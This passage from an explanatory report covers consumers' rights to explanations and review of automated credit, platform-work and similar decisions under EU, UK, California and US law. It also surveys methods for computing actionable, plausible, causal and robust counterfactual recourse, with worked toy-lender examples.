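Consumer credit now has such a specific law, the new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans up to 100,000 euros but not mortgages. The relevant part is Article 18, *Obligation to assess the creditworthiness of the consumer* (European Parliament and Council, 2023). Because this is a directive, an applicant relies on the national law that implements it. If her country is late in implementing it, she cannot sue a private lender on the directive alone.

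Article 18(8) applies whenever the creditworthiness assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". Górski (2026) points out in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that this is a much lower threshold than the GDPR's. The article applies whether the toy lender's software refuses the applicant, a credit officer does so after studying the score, or an outside agency supplied the score. The processing doesn't have to involve AI.

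The consumer then has a right to human intervention, which the directive defines as three entitlements. She can obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. She can also give the lender her own view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The lender must tell her about this right. Under Article 18(9), a lender that rejects an application must also inform her, where applicable, that it used automated processing, that she can have a human assess her application, and how she can contest the decision. An applicant should therefore learn from the refusal how to get a review, even if she has never heard of the GDPR or the AI Act.

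Article 18(8) is less clear about what the explanation must contain. Górski lists possible meanings of "logic", from the fact that the lender used an AI system to the formula that turned the applicant's data into a score. As under the GDPR, a counterfactual would probably be only part of the explanation, because it describes how different data would change the decision but not the logic or the risks. Górski also argues that technical explanations are little use to consumers and that the right should include a legal justification for the decision, which Article 18(8) does not mention.

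Other paragraphs of Article 18 do give the applicant standards for checking the decision. The lender must base its assessment on relevant and accurate information about her income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and must verify that information appropriately. It may not use sensitive data such as health data, treat social networks as an outside source, or rely exclusively on her credit history.

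This affects which explanation she needs. She could argue that her time at her current address is not a financial or economic circumstance, and the toy lender could reply that it indicates a stable household. The dispute would be reasonable, but she can start it only if she knows that this counted, and she would not learn that from the counterfactual about her debt. If the lender had failed to record a repayment, however, that counterfactual would point her to the duty to use accurate information.

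The directive does not specify who carries out the review, how long it may take or what would oblige the lender to change its decision. An employee could recompute 0.46 from the same data and confirm the refusal. National laws may set stricter terms.

Górski concludes that Article 86 of the AI Act does not apply to credit scoring at all, because paragraph 3 gives precedence to the directive. This is nearly right for loans within the directive's scope, since an explanation of the automated processing and its effects will usually cover the system's role as well. But Aisha, the mortgage applicant in Huang and Grote's example, would fall outside the directive. She would have to rely on the GDPR, or on Article 86 once deployers must comply with it.

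### Platform workers

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 has the most detailed procedure of the three EU laws. It covers people who work through platforms such as delivery and ride-hailing apps, whether or not they are employees. Article 11 entitles them to an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, and to a contact person at the platform who can discuss the decision. A platform that suspends a worker's account, refuses payment or takes a similarly serious step must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect.

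The worker can then request a review, and the platform must send a precise and substantiated written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it, or pay compensation if correction is impossible. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. As with the credit directive, a worker in a country that missed the deadline cannot enforce the rules directly against a private platform.

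### The UK and California

On 5 February 2026 the UK replaced Article 22 in its own version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles generally permit significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data. But the controller must give people information about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. This resembles the Commission's 2025 proposal for the EU but goes further, since a UK lender does not normally need to show that automation is necessary for a contract. UK courts may consider the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling but are not bound by it, so they could require a narrower or wider explanation.

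California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated decision-making technology. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making about matters such as jobs, housing, education, health care and lending. Businesses already using it for these significant decisions must comply from 1 January 2027. A business must tell consumers in advance that it uses the technology. If a consumer asks, it must also explain the technology's logic and the outcome for that consumer.

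Consumers can also opt out, with some exceptions. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. Businesses can therefore often choose to offer Californians an opt-out instead of a review. The rules mention lending but will help few rejected borrowers, because California's privacy statute exempts personal data that federal financial privacy law covers. That federal law covers most data in consumer loan applications.

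### Principal reasons in US credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has given American borrowers a right to reasons since the 1970s. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes with official interpretations in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, implements the statute. A lender that refuses a consumer must either state the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell her that she can request them, whether a person or a computer made the decision.

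The interpretations describe two acceptable ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to find the principal reasons. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and pick out the factors with the largest shortfalls. One method uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the passing mark. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results.

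Suppose the toy lender's average applicant earns 3,000 euros a month, owes 8,000 euros and has lived at the same address for 40 months. The shortfall is 0.04 × (30 − 24) = 0.24 for income, 0.05 × (12 − 8) = 0.20 for debt and 0.01 × (40 − 10) = 0.30 for time at the address. The table also shows the results of the other method, using invented averages for applicants who only just passed.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of all applicants | Shortfall | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
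|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €2,400 | €3,000 | 0.24 | €2,600 | 0.08 |
| Debt | €12,000 | €8,000 | 0.20 | €10,000 | 0.10 |
| Months at address | 10 | 40 | 0.30 | 8 | −0.02 |

Under the first method, the lender lists her time at her address as the first reason, followed by income and debt. Under the second, it lists debt first and leaves out her time at the address, because she has lived there slightly longer than people who barely passed. The regulation allows both methods.

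The first reason may not be the easiest to change. If the applicant has savings, she could repay 2,800 euros of debt tomorrow and reach the threshold of 0.60, but she would have to wait 14 months to gain as much from her length of residence. The shortfalls don't show this because they measure her distance from the average applicant, who scores 1.20. They add up to 0.74, although she is only 0.14 below the threshold. With three shortfalls of similar size, the lender should list all of them, but it does not have to state how much of a change would be enough. Under the interpretations, it may even write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

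Principal reasons have an advantage over a counterfactual that the lender picks freely, because the lender may not leave any of them out. It must disclose the actual reasons even when the applicant cannot see what a factor has to do with creditworthiness, according to a CFPB reminder quoted by CDIA, the trade association of US credit bureaus. An applicant refused for "length of residence" after twenty years in her home has good cause to suspect an error. Regulation B does not entitle her to have the lender review the decision, but the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act lets her dispute incorrect information in a credit bureau's file.

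The CFPB had applied these rules to complex models in two guidance documents. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithms make those reasons difficult to identify. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024) addressed lenders that use AI and just tick the nearest entry on the regulation's sample form. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its list *Withdrawn Guidance*.

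The withdrawal did not change the statute or Regulation B, neither of which exempts complex models. A lender that cannot identify the reasons for its model's decision still breaks the law if it sends vague or inaccurate ones. Borrowers have lost the regulator's explicit statement of this rule and can no longer count on the CFPB to enforce it, but they can still sue.

The laws differ as follows in what they require and in whether a review comes with it.

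| Law | Who owes what | Applies | Does a review follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer explains the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, on request | Since 2 August 2026, but probably not yet to existing systems | No |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender explains the credit assessment, on request | Since 20 November 2026, through national law | Yes, on request |
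| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | The platform explains decisions that software took or supported, with written reasons for serious ones | National laws due by 2 December 2026 | Yes, with a reply within two weeks |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The controller gives information about significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Since 5 February 2026 | Yes, if the person contests the decision |
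| California's rules | The business explains the logic and the outcome, on request | From 1 January 2027 | Only if the business offers an appeal |
| US Regulation B | The lender states the principal reasons, in the notice or on request | In force | No |

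## How are realistic and actionable counterfactuals computed?

None of these laws specifies how a lender should find a counterfactual. An obvious starting point is Wachter and colleagues' method, which searches for the nearest input that produces a different result. Because it treats every feature as freely adjustable, it can return an applicant who is younger, holds half a credit card, or has a combination of income and debt that no customer has ever had. Researchers have fixed these faults one by one, but each fix requires someone to supply information that the classifier does not contain, such as what a person can change and what else changes as a result.

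### Permitted actions

Ustun and colleagues search for actions instead of profiles. An action is a list of changes, one for each feature, and an action set specifies which changes a person can make. Race allows no change, a doctorate can go from "no" to "yes" but not back, and the number of credit cards must be a whole number. The search then solves

$$\min_{a\in A(x)}\ \mathrm{cost}(a;x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+a)=+1$$

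Here $x$ is the applicant's profile, $a$ the action, $A(x)$ the action set, and $f(x+a)=+1$ means that the classifier approves the changed profile.

They solve this with an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Each feature has a grid of permitted changes, each with a numerical penalty, and yes-or-no variables mark which changes the action uses. For a linear classifier, the approval condition is a single inequality requiring the weighted changes to add up to at least the missing points. A standard solver returns either the permitted action with the lowest penalty or a proof that no permitted action works. In their experiments, this took less than a tenth of a second per person.

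Suppose the toy lender's applicant, who is 0.14 short, needs the loan this month. She can raise her income in steps of 100 euros, each reducing the shortfall by 0.04, and repay debt in steps of 1,000 euros, each reducing it by 0.05. Someone has assigned 3 points of effort to each income step and 2 to each debt step.

| What she can do at most | Cheapest action | Score | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
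| Earn €300 more, repay €3,000 | Repay €3,000 | 0.61 | 6 |
| Earn €300 more, repay €2,000 | Earn €100 more and repay €2,000 | 0.60 | 7 |
| Earn €200 more, repay €1,000 | None | 0.59 at best | – |

The result in the last row is proven, but only for this action set. If she could wait one month, her longer residence would add the missing 0.01.

The cost assigned to each change, meaning how hard it is to make, is also a choice. Ustun and colleagues suggest measuring it by how far the change moves someone in the population's percentile ranking. One of their formulas treats changes near the top as harder, so moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income counts as more than six times as hard as moving from the 50th to the 55th. Unless an expert sets other weights, the formulas treat a given percentile shift as equally hard for every feature, which is plainly wrong for someone with savings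 and no prospect of a raise.

### What the audits found

Ustun and colleagues used the method to audit classifiers they had trained on three public credit datasets. They measured difficulty by the largest percentile shift in any one feature, so a difficulty of 0.20 means the person must move at least 20 percentiles on some feature.

In an experiment with data on 30,000 credit card customers, varying a setting that makes a classifier use fewer features had little effect on accuracy. But at low settings everyone had an action available that would change the decision, while at higher ones a growing number of people had none, and the median cost for the rest rose from 0.20 to 0.39. A developer who looked only at accuracy might never notice this. The obstacle was a feature recording whether the customer had ever defaulted, which no action can change. A developer could replace it with one recording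 whether the customer had defaulted recently, which can change with time.

The second audit used data on 150,000 people and compared a classifier trained on all ages with one trained without anyone under 35. The median cost for young adults was 0.14 under the classifier trained on all ages and 0.66 under the other. The third audit used 1,000 German loan applications and found that costs differed between men and women with similar predicted risk, although the classifier did not use gender.

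The researchers built these models themselves and made their own assumptions about what people can change, so the figures do not measure how many real borrowers have no way to get approved. They do show that ordinary development choices can unintentionally take recourse away from people.

### When no action exists

*Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych et al., 2023) gives a small example of how this happens. A lender predicts repayment from two yes-or-no features, whether someone has applied before and whether they are at least 60. Neither can change from "yes" to "no". Of 150 past borrowers, 42 had "yes" for both, and 27 of those defaulted. A lender using the most accurate classifier therefore refuses everyone in this group, including people like the 15 who repaid, and nothing they do will change the prediction.

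Kothari and colleagues detect such cases by listing every profile a person can reach and querying the model on each. This works for any type of model, including ones too complex for Ustun and colleagues' program, but each feature must have a limited number of values. If the list is incomplete and contains no approved profile, the method returns no verdict. Most other methods cannot prove that no action exists. Some search only among the profiles of past customers, so they may miss an available action. Others return "actions" that break the rules.

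The laws discussed so far do not guarantee anyone a way to get approved, so a refusal is not unlawful merely because the applicant cannot change it. But the lender must still explain the refusal to her under the GDPR or US credit law. If its software produces only actionable advice, the lender would have no explanation to send her.

A proof that no action exists may also help her contest the decision, because it means that something she cannot change, or cannot change enough, keeps her from being approved. That may be an old default, which a lender can have good reason to consider, or her age or sex, which discrimination law protects. To find out, someone has to rerun the search with the unchangeable features included. Ustun and colleagues propose that legislators treat recourse as a policy goal of its own, for example by requiring lenders to audit for it or to list available actions in every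 refusal.

### Staying close to real people

Every change in an action set can be possible and the resulting profile can still be one that hardly anyone has. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, give the example of a low-skilled mortgage applicant who is told that double the salary would have qualified them. They also warn that classifiers tend to be less reliable where data are sparse. Someone who follows the advice and ends up with a rare profile may get the loan and then default.

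The simplest remedy is a density constraint, which discards counterfactuals in regions with too few past customers. Another is to train a generative model to estimate how likely each combination of features is. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) counts a profile as plausible if it is at least as likely under its generative model as the applicant's current profile, so the test is less strict for an unusual applicant than for a typical one.

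Poyiadzi and colleagues want a plausible route as well as a plausible destination. Their method, FACE, treats each person in the training data as a point and links people whose profiles are similar. Each link has a length that depends on how common the profiles between its two ends are:

$$w_{ij}=-\log\hat p\!\left(\frac{x_i+x_j}{2}\right)\cdot\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert$$

The first factor is small where the estimated density $\hat p$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is high. The second is the ordinary distance between the two profiles. FACE then searches for the shortest path from the applicant to someone whom the classifier approves with enough confidence and whose profile is common enough. For example, a direct link of distance 1.0 through a region of density 0.1 has a length of 2.30. Two links of distance 0.7 each, through a region of density 0.5, have a combined length of 0.97, so the detour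 is shorter. The applicant can also have links removed, such as all those that would involve a divorce.

The published tests of FACE used an artificial dataset and images of handwritten digits, but no loan applicants. In the digit test, FACE turned a zero into an eight through a series of intermediate shapes. When the data describe customers, every point on the path is a different person at a single moment. The existence of two similar customers does not show that one can turn into the other, and the digit test does not reveal this weakness.

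FACE also depends on the lender's records being representative. If the lender has rarely served young people, their region of the data will look sparse, and the method will steer young applicants away from it or find nothing for them. The path ends at a real customer's record, so a lender that passed it on unaltered might disclose that customer's data. Comparing all pairs of 100,000 customers also takes a table of ten billion entries. For this reason, De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues (2022) ran FACE on only a fraction of their data in *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation*. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) also uses a path, but calculates how likely each stretch is with a probabilistic model.

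### Several counterfactuals instead of one

A single plausible counterfactual may still be useless to the person who receives it. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore compute a whole set at once. Their method, DiCE, minimises the following quantity, here as given in *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026):

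$$\sum_{k=1}^{m}\bigl[\mathcal L(x'_k)+\lambda_1\,d(x,x'_k)\bigr]-\lambda_2\det(K)$$

The term $\mathcal L$ penalises candidates that do not change the decision, and $d$ is the distance from the applicant. The determinant of $K$ measures diversity. Each entry of $K$ is $1/(1 + r)$, where $r$ is the distance between two of the counterfactuals. For two counterfactuals, the determinant is therefore 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart.

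This example uses two pairs of valid counterfactuals for the toy applicant, the invented spreads from the first section, and DiCE's default weights, $\lambda_1=0.5$ and $\lambda_2=1$.

| Pair | Total distance | Diversity | Result (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months at address; 25 months at address | 0.725 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Income of €2,750; debt of €9,200 | 1.10 | 0.77 | −0.22 |

DiCE chooses the second pair, although its members are further from the applicant. If $\lambda_2$ were below about 0.26, it would choose the first pair and give her two nearly identical counterfactuals. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) describes the trade-off between these two weights as inherent. The developer sets the weights without knowing anything about the individual applicant.

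Ustun and colleagues get variety by finding the easiest action, forbidding that combination of features and solving the program again, until no combination is left. With the toy lender's three features, this produces at most seven actions. It guarantees that each action changes a different combination of features, whereas DiCE only rewards distance between counterfactuals.

Most methods also aim for sparsity, which *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) describes as modifying only a limited number of features. After its search, DiCE can undo changes that turn out to be unnecessary. But sparsity can make a counterfactual less plausible. People who earn much more usually differ in other respects too, so a profile in which only the salary has changed may fit few people.

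### From profiles to interventions

All these methods identify which features should have different values. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) object in *Algorithmic Recourse* that a person who acts on one feature usually changes others as well. They propose using a causal model to find the intervention that takes the least effort and to calculate the person's resulting profile.

Their example is someone with a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank. A lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000, and this applicant only gets to $200,000. The nearest counterfactual is a balance of $30,000. But in this invented world people save 30% of their salary, so a raise would increase the balance too. Karimi and colleagues calculate the effect of a $10,000 raise in three steps:

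1. **Abduction** works out what is particular to this person. Thirty per cent of the salary is $22,500, so $2,500 of the balance comes from something else.
2. **Action** sets the salary to $85,000 and leaves the rule about saving in place.
3. **Prediction** recalculates everything that depends on the salary. The new balance is $25,500 plus the same $2,500, or $28,000.

The total is now exactly $225,000. By the paper's measure, which divides each change by the feature's range, the raise takes about half as much effort as adding $5,000 to the balance directly. But it produces a profile further from the original than the direct addition does, so a search for the nearest profile would not have found it.

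The side effect helps here, whereas the toy applicant's move to another city made her lose the loan. Karimi and colleagues note that one action can change several features, as when a new job changes both income and length of employment. They leave such actions to later work, but the same three steps apply. Abduction records that the applicant's debt is 12,000 euros, which the move does not affect. The action sets her income to the new salary and her months at the address to zero, and prediction gives the new score.

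| Action | Income | Months at address | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job nearby at €2,750 | €2,750 | 10 | 0.60 | Approved |
| Job in another city at €2,750 | €2,750 | 0 | 0.50 | Refused |
| The same job, applying ten months after the move | €2,750 | 10 | 0.60 | Approved |
| Job in another city at €3,000 | €3,000 | 0 | 0.60 | Approved |

Whether 2,750 euros is enough depends on which job she finds. If she has to move, she either needs 250 euros more or has to wait ten months.

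Karimi and colleagues also tested their method on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man classified as a risk, the older approach recommended waiting six years. Theirs recommended waiting one year and borrowing 800 less, which would also shorten the loan by two months. This required 42% less effort. Across 50 people, the older recommendations required on average 39% more effort than theirs when the classifier was a logistic regression and 65% more when it was a decision tree.

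Karimi and colleagues prove that, within a given causal model, the intervention requiring the least effort never takes more effort than an action derived from the nearest counterfactual, so it is unsurprising that their method came out ahead. Their only empirical finding is how much effort it saves, and that depends on a causal graph they assumed and equations they fitted to it. They acknowledge this as their main limitation, since the true causal model is rarely known. They reasonably add that ignoring causes is also an assumption, because it implies that no feature affects any other.

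### What the data cannot settle

*Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) shows how much can depend on one causal link, such as the effect of income on spending. Suppose a lender requires income to exceed spending by 1 unit, and an applicant's income exceeds her spending by only 0.5. If her spending stays the same, a raise of 0.5 is enough. If she spends half of any extra income, she needs a raise of 1. If she spends all of it, no raise will get her the loan.

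A lender could in principle estimate this link from its records. But Plečko and colleagues describe a case in which no such estimate helps. An applicant scores 0.5 on some measure and needs 1 to get the loan. The recommended action raises the average score by 1, and she is 0.5 above the average for people who have not taken it. In one causal model she keeps this advantage, reaches 1.5 and gets the loan. In the other, whatever put her above average now puts her 0.5 below the new average, so she stays at 0.5 and is refused again. Because personal deviations are spread symmetrically around the average, the population looks the same under both models, and neither observation nor a randomised experiment could distinguish them.

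The second model is odd, and a lender may have good reasons to think it unlikely, but those reasons are assumptions that don't come from the data. Records of the same people before and after they act can help, and Plečko and colleagues develop methods for using them. Such records would also show circumstances that change between two applications, which earlier causal methods hold fixed. Few lenders are likely to have these records for the actions they recommend.

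### Individual limits and missing information

Even a correct causal model does not show what a particular applicant is able to do. Budde and colleagues propose asking the applicant, before computing any counterfactuals, to mark the features she cannot change and rank the others by how hard they are to change. The search then keeps the marked features fixed and penalizes changes to the others according to their difficulty.

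The test compared two methods on artificial loan data modelled on the German dataset, with four features that people could in principle change. One method searched a grid exhaustively, used the true causal equations and rejected every implausible profile. The other was a neural network that favoured plausible profiles but did not rule out implausible ones. The table shows the results as individuals could change fewer of the four features.

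| Features the person can change | Exhaustive search: valid recommendation | Neural network: valid | Neural network: plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 99.9% | 89% |
| 3 | 80% | 99.5% | 69% |
| 2 | 54% | 99% | 48% |
| 1 | 22% | 84% | 26% |

The exhaustive search increasingly found no recommendation, while the network kept producing recommendations that led to unlikely profiles. An organisation that reported only how many recommendations were valid would prefer the network, and could miss that half of the network's recommendations to people with two options were implausible.

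Budde and colleagues drew each person's limits at random, so the table does not indicate how many real applicants would be left without advice. It does show that the aims conflict even when the causal model is perfect. Rankings alone did less damage. Validity in the exhaustive search stayed at 96%, and the share of people whose recommendation involved their least preferred feature fell from 61% to as low as 39%. If people cannot change their least preferred feature at all, even 39% is a large share to leave with advice they cannot follow.

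In another simulation, race affected only which features a person could change, but recommendations for some groups still became harder to carry out and less plausible. An audit that assumed everyone had the same options would have missed this.

The lender may also lack information about the applicant's current situation. *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (Galwaduge and Samarabandu, 2026) considers an applicant who at first provides only basic details, perhaps for privacy or lack of time, and is refused. The method chooses which further detail to request by comparing how much it would add to the explanation with its acquisition cost. On seven public datasets from finance and medicine, it needed substantially fewer features than existing methods for choosing what to collect, with comparable accuracy. However, an applicant may have to hand over more data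 to learn what she could do to get approved.

Across all these methods, most of the assumptions come from the organisation that made the decision.

| Assumption | Who usually supplies it | What an error does |
|---|---|---|
| Which changes people can make | The lender or its developers | Hides available actions or recommends impossible ones |
| What each change costs | The developers, unless someone asks the applicant | Recommends the wrong action as the easiest |
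| Representative data | The lender's records of past customers | Makes unusual applicants' options look implausible |
| The causal graph and equations | Experts, or estimates from data | Promises approval for actions that will fail |
| The applicant's own limits | The applicant, if anyone asks | Leaves her with advice she cannot follow |

### How hard is the search?

Each added requirement can also make the computation harder. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) collected the known results in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*. Nearly all of these results are for features with a limited number of values. For a single linear classifier or decision tree, an algorithm can find the nearest counterfactual in polynomial time, meaning that the running time does not grow exponentially with the size of the model. For neural networks and combinations of many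 trees, the problem is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. Most researchers doubt that P = NP, which would make a huge range of seemingly intractable problems easy.

Finding the nearest counterfactual for a linear classifier is easy, but it becomes NP-complete if the counterfactual must also be plausible and a neural network judges plausibility. Artelt and colleagues found no complexity results for causal counterfactuals.

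They also prove that finding an approximate answer is hard in general. For simple neural networks, combinations of trees and classifiers that compare an applicant with similar past cases, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within even a million times the optimum, again unless P = NP. The optimum is the smallest possible sum of prediction error and weighted cost, as in Wachter and colleagues' formula.

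These results concern the worst case. Ustun and colleagues' solver took a fraction of a second because their models were linear and had few features, and Artelt and colleagues accept that quick methods without guarantees often give useful explanations. A lender therefore cannot refuse to explain a decision on the grounds that counterfactuals are hard to compute. The CJEU has already rejected complexity as an excuse, and none of the laws above requires the nearest counterfactual.

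The difficulty of computing counterfactuals mainly affects what a lender may claim. A lender can check that a change would have been enough by running the classifier once on the changed profile. But a quick search that stops early can't show that a change is the smallest one needed, or that the applicant could have done nothing, because both claims cover every possible alternative. Artelt and colleagues suggest that organisations may have to rule out some types of model where such exact answers matter.

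## Does following a recourse recommendation lead to approval?

Checking a recommendation against the classifier only shows what the lender would decide today. The applicant needs time to act on it, and the lender may be using a different classifier by the time she applies again. In their survey, Karimi and colleagues list a fixed model and an unchanging world among the assumptions behind existing recourse methods.

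Suppose the toy lender's applicant pays off 2,800 euros. Her score is now exactly 0.60, ignoring the extra months at her address. But the lender has since raised its threshold to 0.65, so it refuses her again, and she would have to repay another 1,000 euros to qualify. The explanation she followed, "With a debt of 9,200 euros, you would have got the loan", is still true of the first decision.

### When the lender updates its model

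Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, measured how often recommendations fail when an organisation retrains its classifier. They trained a classifier, computed recommendations for the people it refused, trained a second classifier on newer or corrected data, and ran the recommended profiles through the second one. The table shows how many recommendations failed for bail records from 1978 and 1980, and for German credit data before and after coding errors were corrected.

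| Classifier | Bail, Wachter's method | Bail, Ustun's method | Credit, Wachter's method | Credit, Ustun's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (linear) | 98% | 97% | 4% | 8% |
| Support vector machine (linear) | 100% | 3% | 0% | 100% |
| Random forest (many trees) | 1% | 0% | 37% | 35% |
| Gradient boosting (many trees) | 0% | 0% | 24% | 8% |

No classifier or method was reliable in every test. Recommendations for the logistic regressions on the bail data failed even though those classifiers were at least 94% accurate before and after the update. Recommendations from a causal model also failed, including 96% of those for a random forest on the credit data. In a third test, on school records, at least 30% of recommendations failed wherever a method found any. But that test replaced a classifier for Jordan with one for Kuwait, which is a bigger change than most updates, and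 each dataset covered fewer than 130 students.

The extreme results are less surprising because a search for the smallest change stops as soon as the classifier approves. Many recommendations therefore lie just past the threshold, and a small shift can defeat them all. Rawal and colleagues derive a formula for linear classifiers, assuming that the distances past the threshold follow an exponential distribution. If the average distance is $m$ and the threshold rises by $\delta$, the share that fails is $1-e^{-\delta/m}$. With an average of 0.02 and a rise of 0.05, 92% fail. Recommendations that require smaller changes are therefore more likely to fail, although most methods aim to keep the change small.

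### The price of a safety margin

The obvious remedy is to recommend a bit more than the current model requires. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, proposed the first method for this, called ROAR, which prepares for the worst change in the model's weights within set limits:

$$\arg\min_{x''}\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\ell\bigl(f_{w+\delta}(x''),1\bigr)+\lambda\,c(x,x'')$$

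$x''$ is the recommended profile, $\delta$ is a change in the model's weights, and $\Delta$ is the set of changes to prepare for. The term $\ell$ is large when the changed model would reject the profile, and $c$ measures the burden on the applicant. The algorithm finds the change in weights that makes $\ell$ largest for the current recommendation, adjusts the recommendation, and repeats both steps until the result settles.

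For the toy lender, suppose that each weight could become up to 10% less favourable to the applicant. In the worst case, the weights would be 0.036 for income, 0.055 for debt and 0.009 for months at the address. To be approved under these weights, she would need to repay 5,600 euros instead of 2,800, cutting her debt to about 6,400 euros, which gives 0.864 − 0.352 + 0.090 = 0.602. That would also get her past the raised threshold of 0.65, since her score under the original weights would be 0.74. But if the lender changes nothing, she will have repaid 2,800 euros more than she needed to for approval.

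The following results are for logistic regression. Cost is the sum of the changes to all features, after scaling.

| Change in the data | Wachter's method: still valid | Cost | ROAR: still valid | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, corrected | 54% | 1.02 | 94% | 3.13 |
| Small-business loans, different years | 31% | 3.57 | 98% | 3.14 |
| Student grades, different school | 29% | 8.37 | 67% | 10.88 |

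In the second row, ROAR's recommendations stay valid more often and have a lower cost, which suggests that Wachter's search had not found the nearest counterfactuals. Ustun's method found recommendations with an average cost of 1.50, but only 16% of them stayed valid. *RecourseBench* (2026) repeated the ROAR experiments, and 36 of 72 figures were within 15% of the originals. Average validity mostly matched, but one of the two cost measures often did not. The finding that ROAR's recommendations stay valid longer is therefore more reliable than any exact figure for their cost.

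ROAR also covers some models that no lender would adopt, because a small change in weights can make predictions much worse. *ElliCE* (2026) instead considers models that fit the data almost as well as the best one. It approximates this set with an ellipsoid and guarantees that a recommendation would lead to approval under every model inside it. This can spare applicants unnecessary effort, but the guarantee concerns models that fit the existing data. After a recession, the model that best fits the lender's new data may be outside the set.

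A safety margin can also affect some groups more than others. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) tested ROAR, ElliCE and a third method on 39 datasets. Recommendations survived retraining more often when they moved people to regions where favourable outcomes clearly outnumbered unfavourable ones in the data. Those regions usually reflect how the majority behaves. In most settings, the gap between groups in the burden of recourse was larger when recommendations were more robust, and it could keep growing after validity had reached its maximum. In hiring, such a method might steer a self-taught applicant towards a formal degree because employers' models reliably reward degrees.

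### When people miss the target

Applicants rarely follow a recommendation exactly. If the applicant in the toy example repays 2,600 euros instead of the recommended 2,800, her score is 0.59 and the lender refuses her.

Robust methods allow for this too, but their margins can be far too large. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) found that ROAR's recommendations for linear models nearly always survived imprecise action, but required changes up to 30 times as large as the paper's own method did and involved at least half of the features. For a neural network, the average change could exceed the distance between the two most dissimilar people in the dataset. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ROAR, which was built to handle changes in the model rather than imprecise action, but it shows that validity alone is a poor guide to whether advice is usable.

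Doing more than the lender asked can also fail. In the toy formula, lower debt always helps, but this need not be true of more complex models. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a loan applicant who assumes that her counterfactual will still hold if her income and account balance exceed the targets, or if she is two years older when she reapplies. Neither assumption is safe with a complex model. A lender can address the first by training a classifier whose score never falls as income rises, and the second by computing the recommendation for her age when she reapplies.

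### When many people follow the same advice

Recommendations can also fail when many people follow them. Suppose the toy lender has money for 40 loans per 100 applicants, and the 40th-best score is 0.60. If 20 rejected applicants follow the lender's advice and raise their scores to exactly 0.60, then 60 people meet the old threshold, with those 20 at the bottom of the ranking, and only 40 can get loans.

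Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, simulated people following recourse recommendations on four public and two artificial datasets, with a fixed scoring model and a fixed share of places. Advice to reach the old threshold took effort to follow but barely raised approvals compared with nobody acting. Higher targets raised approvals more but required more effort. In one test with income data, a larger limit on each person's effort raised approvals among those initially refused from 9.6% to 51.4%, while average effort rose from 0.05 to 1.11. Giving everyone the same higher target led to about as many approvals with an average effort of 0.61.

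Better advice does not increase the number of places, though. If there is room for 40% of applicants, at most two thirds of the other 60% can get in, and that would displace everyone accepted before. Jabbari's method therefore also selects which applicants to advise, which avoids wasted effort but raises a question of fairness. In one test, it gave recommendations to 84% of eligible men and 67% of eligible women. This all matters most for universities and employers, since a lender that approves everyone below a certain risk can keep its threshold where it is.

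Such a lender will still eventually retrain its model on the people who followed its advice, and the new model may reject them. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that screens applicants for a software job. Its model favours people with a master's degree and people who are active on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Rejected applicants can earn a degree, which teaches them something, or install a tool that generates GitHub activity automatically. If many choose the tool, GitHub activity stops indicating skill, the next model gives it no weight, and the company rejects those applicants again.

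### Changing the score or changing the outcome

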